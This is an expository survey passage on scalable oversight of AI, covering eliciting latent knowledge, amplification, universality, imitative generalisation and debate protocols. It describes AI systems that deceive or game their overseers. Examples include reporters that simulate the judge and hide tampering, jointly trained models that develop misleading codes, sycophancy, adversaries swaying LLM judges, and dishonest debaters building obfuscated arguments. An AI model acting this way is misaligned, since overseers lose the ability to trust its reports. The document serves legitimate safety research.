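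Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with an unambiguous answer in people's own terms. Whether somebody has stolen the diamond is usually such a question. Friedl and colleagues leave ontology mismatch out of their theorems, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's model of the world. Their definition of honesty does not apply in such a case, because it requires the agent to have a probability for each possible answer.

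### Penalties meant to favour honesty

When two reporters give the same answers in training, developers can still try to separate them by penalizing features such as size or running time. Christiano and colleagues examine several such penalties in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would fail. The breaker can win with any conceivable failure, however unlikely. A counterexample therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but the method might still work in practice.

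The simplest proposal is to penalize complexity. In Christiano's 2020 argument, the simulator reuses the predictor's knowledge of people, which keeps its description short. Christiano and colleagues instead consider a simulator that contains its own complete model of human reasoning, because preventing reporters from reusing the predictor's knowledge would not rule it out. An honest reporter might be simpler than this simulator, since it only has to translate the concepts that the questions are about.

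But the size of the simulator depends only on the human model, while the honest reporter can grow with the predictor. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Its imagined inhabitants see only rough counts of living cells and think in terms of objects that move around, while the predictor tracks the individual cells. To report on an object, the honest reporter needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the inhabitants' own rules, such as "moves diagonally", which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the honest reporter.

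A penalty on computation faces a similar problem. The honest reporter has an advantage because it can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator must reason through the human model for every question. But if the predictor's network has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, the honest reporter may have to look at a great many of them to answer even a simple question. The simulator needs little computation if the human inferences are easy. Some are extremely hard, such as recovering an encrypted message, but these might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less decisive than the others, and think that a clever choice of training questions might give the honest reporter a large enough advantage.

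One refinement penalises a reporter for using results that the predictor reaches late in its calculation. Suppose that a robber takes the diamond and puts a fake screen, which might rip later, in front of the camera. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated whether the screen rips. However, a different robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows a diamond, and then steal the real one only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has rigged the camera, the judge is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether he will take it. In this case, a reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that the judge will think so can answer before the honest one.

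Developers can also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. In one of the paper's examples, some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one memory location. The predictor has learned that these plans tamper with the camera 49 percent of the time, but the judge assigns tampering only a 1 percent chance. Both assign a 1 percent chance to the vault stopping the robber. The diamond looks safe if either event occurs, so it looks safe in about half of the predicted videos.

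An honest reporter would report tampering in 49 percent of these cases and a successful defence in 1 percent, and the two would be independent. The simulator would reason as the judge does. When the diamond looks safe, the judge has two equally unlikely explanations and gives them roughly even odds. Over all the cases, the simulator therefore reports about a 25 percent chance of tampering and a 25 percent chance of a successful defence, but almost never both. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 percent of the time. Someone who looked at all the answers might notice the discrepancy without knowing anything about how the tampering works.

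A more elaborate simulator could look for these patterns and remove them from its answers. To do so, it must identify where the judge's expectations are wrong. Finding these errors by running the full predictor many times would take a great deal of computation, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the judge's network has size N and the predictor's has size 10<sup>12</sup>N, a model of size 2N could reveal many of the judge's errors with a tiny fraction of the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

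Developers could also reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI system that cannot see the predictor's calculation. If the second system has to predict what a jeweller will say about the stone next week, learning that the diamond is now a fake would help. An evaluation simulator would leave this out. But if the two systems train together, they could develop a code in which "the diamond is safe" might mean that the stone is real, and "the diamond remains safe" that it is a fake. The answers would then help the second system but mislead the people who read them.

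If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful system with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where people see nothing wrong is probably not just simulating people. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming, or for disagreeing with one another. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that a solution exists even for the worst case.

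### Describing the evaluator to the model

A model that adapts its answers to its evaluator might still be useful if developers could choose the evaluator it adapts to. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on this idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Every training prompt contains a description of the evaluator and its flaws. When developers use the finished model, they replace this with a description of a better evaluator than any used in training.

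The method is meant to address systematic errors in feedback. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its mistakes, but other faults persist, such as sycophancy (tending to agree with the user). In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classified a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as right or wrong. It received 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving one, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. It received at least 1 point for approving a right answer and none for rejecting one. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described its value. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

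The model trained with correct descriptions approved 21.6 percent of wrong answers (its false-positive rate), compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6 percent for one trained with randomly shuffled descriptions. Accuracy was 73.8 percent with correct descriptions, 51.5 percent without descriptions, and 48.4 percent with shuffled ones. These are averages over nine training runs per method, but the results with correct descriptions varied widely. The model learned to follow the descriptions in six runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

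The scoring rule made this problem easier than the SmartVault one. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than approving it, so honest answers scored best in part of the training. The model could tell from the descriptions which part, and the test description continued the same pattern. The SmartVault's developers have no training examples in which an evaluator rewards a truthful report of tampering that people cannot detect.

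Harris and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, and described the slant in each prompt. They then asked for unbiased writing, which no training prompt had described. The model scored 64.8 percent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 percent after training without descriptions and 49.4 percent after training with shuffled descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0 percent, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted examples. An AI model graded the results, and a related model had written the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the improvement as only an indication that the method works.

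Applied to the SmartVault, the method would use a prompt describing an evaluator who can detect every kind of tampering. The model might respond with its own best guess about the diamond, or with whatever its human labelers would expect such an evaluator to approve. Both kinds of response could fit the training examples equally well, and on questions that people cannot check, the developers could not tell from the answers which kind they were getting.

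## Amplification: building an overseer that knows what the system knows

Developers could try to build a better evaluator instead of describing one to a model. To reward an action correctly, the evaluator must know everything the system knew that bears on whether the action is good. This requirement follows from the problem that Arbital calls informed oversight.

Suppose a system defending a computer network can install one of three patches. The first is an ordinary repair worth 10 points to the owners. The second looks worth 12 points, but the system has worked out that it opens a back door, so its true value is −100. The third looks worth only 2 points, but its true value is 30 because it would stop an attack whose early signs the system has recognised.

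An overseer who lacks both facts gives rewards of 10, 12 and 2, so training pushes the system towards the back door. An overseer who knows about the back door but not the attack gives 10, −100 and 2. The system then learns to install the ordinary repair, and the owners don't benefit from its best discovery.

The overseer does not have to follow every step of the system's computation to know what the system knows. A program that fits a straight line through a million data points does more arithmetic than anyone could follow, but an overseer who has seen the line probably knows everything the program knows about the data.

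### A tree of questions

Amplification tries to meet this standard by letting a person consult copies of the system itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training loop:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
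4. The model trains on many such questions and answers, and learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person returns to the first step with the improved model as an assistant.

At first the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and answers whatever questions are easy enough to answer alone. The model learns to imitate these answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into parts that the model can handle, and the model learns to answer the harder questions too. This continues as long as the person and several copies of the model together do better than one copy.

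Without the training step, answering a single question would take an enormous amount of work. Suppose that everyone who receives a question splits it into ten, down through six levels. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 questions. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 32 years without a break to answer the question at the top, or 139 working years of 2,000 hours. A million people working in parallel could finish in under two hours, but they would have to start again for the next question.

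Developers therefore have to distil the tree into a model that answers in a single step. If a model learned to imitate one unaided person and then went through the loop six times, one call to it would replace the whole tree, provided it learned perfectly each time. If each of these seven rounds of training needed 3,000 examples of human work, people would spend 5,250 hours producing them, or about two and a half working years. The resulting model could answer any number of similar questions.

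Christiano and colleagues reduce the human work further by training a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers. The main model doesn't have to keep the tree's structure and may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the parts independently.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by imitating the results of its own search through possible moves. But amplification has no score like the win or loss determined by the rules of Go. OpenAI's announcement of the method described it as building up a training signal from scratch. The goal is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the model should learn what people want while it learns to be capable.

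Amplification can also help an overseer who has too much to read. Someone who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document can ask assistants about its sections, and they can ask other assistants about paragraphs. The questions get narrower until each depends on a few isolated facts, so nobody has to read the whole document.

### Whether splitting works

Christiano and his co-authors tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

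However, a hand-written program rather than a person split the problems, and the problems had known solutions. The experiments show that a model can learn stably from its own amplified answers. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments provide no evidence that people can split interesting real questions.

In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tested whether dividing a large judgement helps when the total budget stays the same. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 used 116 criteria to grade an attempt to replicate a piece of research. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well its verdicts agreed with those of experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

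A single call that judged all 116 criteria reached an agreement of 0.604. Giving this call the budget of a whole panel left agreement about the same, at 0.598, but dividing the criteria among separate calls with the same total budget raised it to 0.789. In another comparison, a weaker model with divided criteria reached 0.75, while a stronger model that judged everything at once reached 0.68. The stronger model caught up when it received the panel's full budget.

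Dividing a judgement as finely as possible was not always best. In one comparison, judging criteria in groups of 32 produced a higher kappa than judging them one at a time (0.86 against 0.73) and cost a small fraction as much. Division also did not help models that could already handle the undivided task. On 22 questions about the reliability of clinical trials, it raised the weakest of three models from 0.340 to 0.416 but barely changed the scores of the two stronger ones.

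Division also made the judge harder to manipulate. Akinwande and colleagues had an adversary write eight reports claiming that the same work met every criterion, then submit the one the judge received most favourably. On the submission where division helped most, the undivided judge accepted as met 30.3 percent of the criteria that experts considered unmet, compared with 4.2 percent for the divided judge. The average reduction over four submissions was 9 percentage points. Division does not stop an adversary who can persuade the judge on each criterion separately.

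These results suggest that many small judgements can beat one large one, but a list of criteria had already split the task, and every call could see the complete work. An amplified overseer has to find the right subquestions itself, and these may not preserve the purpose of the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

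Some subquestions may also be hard to judge no matter how finely people split the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this even when they agree on the facts. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often this is true of safety research.

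### Universality

Even with perfect splitting, some kinds of reasoning may work but be impossible for people to carry out in any number of steps. In 2019 Christiano proposed universality as a standard for an overseer without such gaps. *Towards formalizing universality* compares a question-answering system A, such as an amplified overseer, with an arbitrary computation C, such as the system it oversees.

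The comparison requires a way to ascribe beliefs to A and C. For A, asking is enough. For C, Christiano allows any reasonable method. Someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers good. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, someone could say it knows that the number is prime. A method is reasonable as long as it does not do the hard work itself. A program that always prints "yes" does not know Fermat's Last Theorem, even though it answers correctly when asked whether the theorem is true.

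The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Let E stand for the expectations of an outside observer, E<sub>A</sub> for those of A, and E<sub>C</sub> for those ascribed to C. From the observer's point of view, A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)] = E[E<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)].

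Whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of A and C, her best estimate of X is what she expects A's estimate to be, so learning C's beliefs never improves on A's judgement. If A puts the chance of rain at 30 percent and C puts it at 80 percent, the observer still puts it at 30 percent after hearing both.

An overseer A is universal if it dominates every computation C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. No fixed overseer can do this, because there is always a larger computation, so Christiano lets A grow with C. Ideally, A would need to be only slightly more powerful than C.

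A universal overseer would solve the problem of informed oversight. In the earlier example, it would know about both the back door and the attack, because the system does. If the overseer rewarded each patch by its estimated value, an observer who trusted the overseer over the system would also expect the highest-scoring patch to be the best.

One of Christiano's examples suggests how an overseer could meet the standard. Suppose C searches for a program that predicts poker games well and finds one that reasons from the rules of poker and a few assumptions, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An amplified overseer can follow each deduction and check how well the assumptions explain past games. If they explain the games well, the overseer has good reason to believe the assumptions and can reach every conclusion the program reaches.

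A harder example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a large table in which each row and column corresponds to an uncertain property of the world, and each entry represents the chance that two properties hold together. The entries must obey logical constraints. For example, if properties 1 and 2 together imply property 3, the chance of 1 and 2 cannot exceed the chance of 1 and 3. Among the tables that obey the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries, and outputs one entry as its forecast.

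An overseer can learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good. But suppose another entry in the table amounts to a 40 percent chance that a particular bank will fail this week. An overseer who cannot interpret the table and puts the chance at 1 percent fails the test, because an observer who heard both numbers and knew the program's record would move her estimate towards 40 percent.

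Christiano thought that a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably learn to interpret the table. The right interpretation would explain both why the entries obey the constraints and why the forecasts succeed, so it might be simpler than treating these as two separate facts. He called this discussion speculative. He also expected none of the practical versions of amplification and debate he listed to be universal without additional mechanisms.

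A commenter objected that nobody can infer a program's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is. However, the definition does not depend on finding a single correct set of beliefs, because a universal overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable ascription of beliefs. Another reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that somebody could ascribe those or any other beliefs to it, but that arbitrary beliefs do not make a program harder to dominate, since no work has gone into making them accurate.

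The definition's dependence on an observer is more awkward. If the observer has just thought of a random number, an overseer who doesn't know the number fails the test, even though the number has nothing to do with C. The guarantee also means only that the observer does not expect the system to fool the overseer, and she could be wrong. Christiano regarded the definition as preliminary and hoped for one that does not depend on an observer.

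### Knowledge that no tree contains

The most serious obstacle is how neural networks learn. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, makes small changes to a network's parameters, and nobody has to be able to give a reason for any of them. After billions of examples, a network might learn that a faint pattern across thousands of measurements tends to precede a machine's failure.

An amplified overseer starts from what people know and proceeds by steps a person can take. It can study the same measurements but may never find the pattern, because none of its subquestions gives anyone a reason to look for it.

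A large enough tree of people could carry out gradient descent by hand, with each person doing one small piece of arithmetic. It would then make the same predictions as the network. But no one in the tree would know what the resulting numbers meant, so the overseer would only have copied the system it could not understand.

When Christiano described inaccessible information in 2020, he expected it to limit amplification eventually. A distilled model learns from the tree's answers, so it will lack whatever the tree never produces. He therefore did not find it very plausible that either amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, because it addresses more obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as speed and experience.

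### Letting people judge the explanation

About a month later, Christiano was more optimistic. He had proposed a method called learning the prior, which changes what training searches for. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

Ordinary training searches for a network that fits the data. Imitative generalisation searches for an explanation, z, that people can use to make predictions themselves. Given examples that each pair an input x with a correct answer y, it chooses the z that maximises

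log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find z before they see the data. The second measures how strongly people who accepted z would expect the correct answer to each example, summed over all the examples.

In Barnes's example, the task is to recognise dog breeds, and every husky in the labelled photos happens to be standing on snow. Suppose there are 100 of these husky photos and two candidate rules. One says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other says that a photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. With either rule, people would give the correct label a probability of 90 percent on each photo. They consider the first rule to have a prior probability of 1 in 100, and the second 1 in a million. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

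| Rule | Log prior | Fit to 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| White lower half | −13.8 | −10.5 | −24.4 |

The sensible rule scores higher, although a network trained directly on the photos might well have learned the snow rule. But the prior outweighs only small differences in fit. If the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 91 percent instead of 90, it would score higher than the sensible rule after 834 photos. To prevent this, the search would have to find a sensible rule that predicts equally well, such as one that describes the dog and adds that these pictures were all winter scenes.

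Nobody could rate every possible rule on every photo, so developers would collect a sample of judgements, mostly by asking people to compare two options, and train models to predict the rest. Once the search has found the best rule, people use it to label some new photos, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns from these labels. Each model only has to handle more cases of the kind it trained on, while the step from snow to grass relies on people's understanding of what a husky is.

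For an AI system that knows more than its overseers, z would have to contain what the system could learn from its data, in a form that people can use to answer other questions. A few pages would not be enough, because a person who had read them would still make worse forecasts than someone with years of practice on the same data, and a trained network might do better than either. Barnes notes that writing down even a vision model's knowledge would take an extremely long text. Christiano considered texts of trillions of words, which a model would produce piece by piece on request. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words.

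People would then need amplification or debate to find the relevant passages and to judge whether the text as a whole is plausible. The proposed fix therefore depends on the methods it is meant to fix, and would need them to do more than before. Each passage might look reasonable to the person reading it even if the whole text would mislead them. The search would also be difficult, because gradient descent adjusts numbers by small amounts and cannot be applied directly to words.

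Barnes also considers using a neural network as z, with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The notes can be much shorter than a full text because the network handles the details of vision. Even a blind person could label photos by checking which neurons had responded.

However, a note that called the snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photos just as well. People could reject this note if they saw that the detector responded without any input from the parts that recognise ears, tails or fur. They would find it much harder to judge notes on a network that predicts how proteins fold, because they have no similar expectations about how it should work. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

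By the end of 2021, Christiano no longer thought the repair would be enough. He and his colleagues concluded that even if amplification, debate and imitative generalisation overcame all their other difficulties, ontology mismatch could still leave people with a z that lacks the concepts they want to ask about.

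## Debate and interactive proofs: checking a computation too large to repeat

An amplified overseer needs an answer to every question in its tree, either from people or from a model trained to replace them. In a debate, two AI systems with opposing interests pick a single path through the tree, and the judge looks only at that path.

Suppose a public ledger lists 2<sup>20</sup> numbers, or 1,048,576, whose true total is 5,000,000. One debater, the claimant, says that the total is 5,000,003. The other, the challenger, disputes this. The judge has no time to add up a million numbers, so the debate proceeds in rounds:

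1. The claimant states the total of each half of the ledger.
2. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the disputed total. If they don't, the claimant loses.
3. The challenger names the half whose figure it disputes, and the next round is about that half alone.

The true sums of the two halves add up to 5,000,000, so a claimant who has to reach 5,000,003 must misstate at least one of them. After the first round 524,288 numbers remain in dispute, and after the twentieth only one remains. The claimant says this number is 8, but the judge looks it up and finds 5. The judge has done 20 additions and read one number. If the original total had been right, the claimant could have given the correct sum every time, and no choice by the challenger would have led to a false claim about an entry.

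The judge can avoid about a million additions because the challenger does them. The challenger needs the true subtotals to name the wrong half in every round. A challenger who guessed would reach a single false entry about once in a million debates. The judge must also be able to inspect the ledger. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

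### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and his co-authors proposed this kind of contest for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In training, a model would play against itself.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first system says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped too early could have chosen either place, so the debate has to continue until neither side expects another statement to change the verdict. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than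 refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

To find out how much such a judge could settle in theory, they replaced the person with a function H that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, the limit that defines the class P. If both sides play perfectly, the first debater wins exactly when

∃x<sub>1</sub> ∀x<sub>2</sub> ∃x<sub>3</sub> … H(q, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, …) = 1.

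Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". There is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge answers yes. A judge who hears no statements can settle only problems in P. A judge who hears one statement can use it as a certificate and so settle problems in NP. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debate settles every problem in PSPACE.

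Board games show why debate is more powerful than a written proof. In the earlier example, proving that an opponent has no winning reply in a ten-move game took a playbook of 24.3 million lines. Two perfect players could settle the same claim by playing one game while the judge checked that they followed the rules.

But perfect play can require an enormous amount of computation. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the exact number of primes up to 2<sup>n</sup>, which proceeds like the one about the ledger and ends with the judge testing whether a single number is prime. For n = 200, the debate takes 200 rounds. An honest debater must know the true counts to win, and the best counting method the paper cites needs about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup> here. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy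 and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later proved, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting at most log(s) + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates and about 43 for a trillion. These figures exclude the debaters' work.

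### Debaters with limited computation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for protocols that work when the debaters also have limited time. They describe a task as instructions that a computer could follow, except that some steps call for human judgement. They model the person as an oracle whose workings nobody can inspect. A protocol is doubly efficient if honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less time than the task would take.

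One of their examples is a long legal contract written by an AI system. Suppose the contract has 5,000 passages and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. The claimant writes out a check of all the passages, including the verdict it expects from the lawyer on each. The challenger goes through the whole list and points to a verdict it considers wrong. The lawyer reads only that passage and decides the debate.

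Lawyers sometimes disagree, so the researchers also designed a version in which the oracle's answers are partly random. At each step, the claimant states the probability that the answer is yes. Each debater then contributes a random number, so neither controls the draw that determines which answer goes into the record. The challenger can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then asks the oracle that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the claimant's figure. A claimant who is right can win at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent.

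The number of repetitions depends on K, which measures how much small errors in the probabilities can change the final result, and not on the length of the task. According to the formula that Holland and colleagues reproduce, even K = 1 requires about 20 million independent answers to the disputed question, far more than anyone could collect from lawyers. The proof uses this number to cover the worst case, and a practical version might need far fewer.

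The claimant also has to write out the entire argument in steps that people could check. For a change to a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because an AI system's own computation can be short while the version that people can judge is too long for the system to produce. The ledger debate avoids this problem because the claimant states only the subtotals the challenger asks about. A debate that spells out an argument only where somebody disputes it is called recursive.

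### Arguments with an error nobody can find

People found a weakness in recursive debate when they tried it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that nobody has a practical way to find. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Suppose a claimant supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one step is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, perhaps from long experience with similar questions, but neither knows which step is wrong. The challenger can only say that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the false one. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, she will miss the false step 90 percent of the time.

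Now suppose the conclusion is true and all 1,000 steps are correct, but a dishonest challenger insists one contains an error. The judge hears nearly the same debate. One side says the argument is sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and the steps she checks are correct. She could distinguish the two cases by checking most of the steps, but then she would have little need for the debaters.

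In a mathematical example, a quick test shows that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still say that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. They found no similar way for a judge to detect the trick in their debaters' arguments about physics.

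In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions from which it can argue for almost anything.

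Length alone does not show that an argument is dishonest, since honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Asking whether the argument matches the debater's real reasons does not help either, because an expert who relies on trained intuition has to construct a different argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write down a checkable argument that supports that confidence.

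Researchers had hoped that debate could establish any conclusion that has a human-understandable argument, even an argument too large to write out. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer using random numbers can check quickly. MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE. In practice, a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for errors or if its conclusion would hold despite a few errors. For example, if an argument fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are false, 50 random checks would find a false step in a failed argument more than 99 percent of the time.

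### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol first published in 2025 uses this difference between fragile and robust arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. The two debaters have different jobs. The prover makes the argument, and the estimator only has to say how likely its parts are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

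1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator states a probability that the right answer is yes, and the prover receives a small expected reward that is larger the more this probability favours its answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
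4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim a provisional answer, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the larger claim. On average, the prover gains if these verdicts differ from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
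6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and the final payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can treat exactly one step as false, with every step equally likely to be the one. This gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance, so the estimates are consistent with each other. The prover must bet against one of them. If it bets that some step is more likely to be true than the estimate, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so on average it gains nothing. A prover that knew where the error was could do better, but the theorem lets the estimator consult the prover's strategy, so the estimator could use that knowledge too.

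A dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities for an honest proof of 1,000 steps. The prover would know that every step was correct, but it would earn only 0.001 by betting on one. The estimator would have rejected a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

The researchers therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose somebody randomly changes some of the true answers to the subclaims, with each answer having a probability of at most ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every such way of changing the answers, the verdict on the larger claim changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means that minor errors in the answers to the subclaims have little effect on the verdict.

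Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the verdict. Changing 17 of the 66 at random would always reverse the verdict, and each study would have about a 26 percent chance of being changed, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The other rows follow from the same calculation.

| Support for the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
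|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies, majority decides | 17 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies, majority decides | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 steps, all of which must hold | 1 | 1,000 |

In this guarantee, d is the number of levels at which the prover splits a claim. A prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is ρ-stable can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does. If the prover answers only a fraction f of questions correctly, some estimator can hold its average reward to f/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> plus a small margin η, even when the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the first prover can average at least 1/256 of a point per debate, while some estimator can hold a prover that is right 80 percent of the time to 0.8/256 plus η.

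Under these conditions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover's strategy is optimal given that the estimator will respond to it as well as it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent.

The estimator needs only modest extra computation when each claim has very few subclaims, but the bound on its computation contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and more than 10<sup>89</sup> for the 99 studies. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs it, because the procedure needs the true answers at every step, so training would have to find the estimator another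 way.

The protocol removes the incentive to make fragile arguments, including honest ones, but does not find the false step in them. A prover that has only fragile arguments for a true claim may therefore be unable to establish it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where the evidence depends on uncertain human judgements. For mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check.

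### Sensitive arguments and the price of checking them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The claimant splits its claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. The challenger then either shows that the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case the claimant loses at once, or picks a part at random for the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining part.

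The challenger only needs to know how the parts combine, not which part is false, to choose each one with the right probability. In the drug example, it picks one of the 66 supporting studies at random. If the drug is in fact ineffective by the agreed rule, at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, so the chance of picking a misreported one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26 percent. The challenger doesn't need to estimate how likely each combination of 99 answers is.

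In general, a false claim has a chance of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> of leading to a false part at the bottom. Suppose each study's result depends on 99 measurements in the same way, and each measurement on 99 readings. A complete check would require 970,299 human judgements. With a limit of ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 300 independent debates, each ending in one judgement, expose it about 99 percent of the time.

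The protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question rather than to an average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

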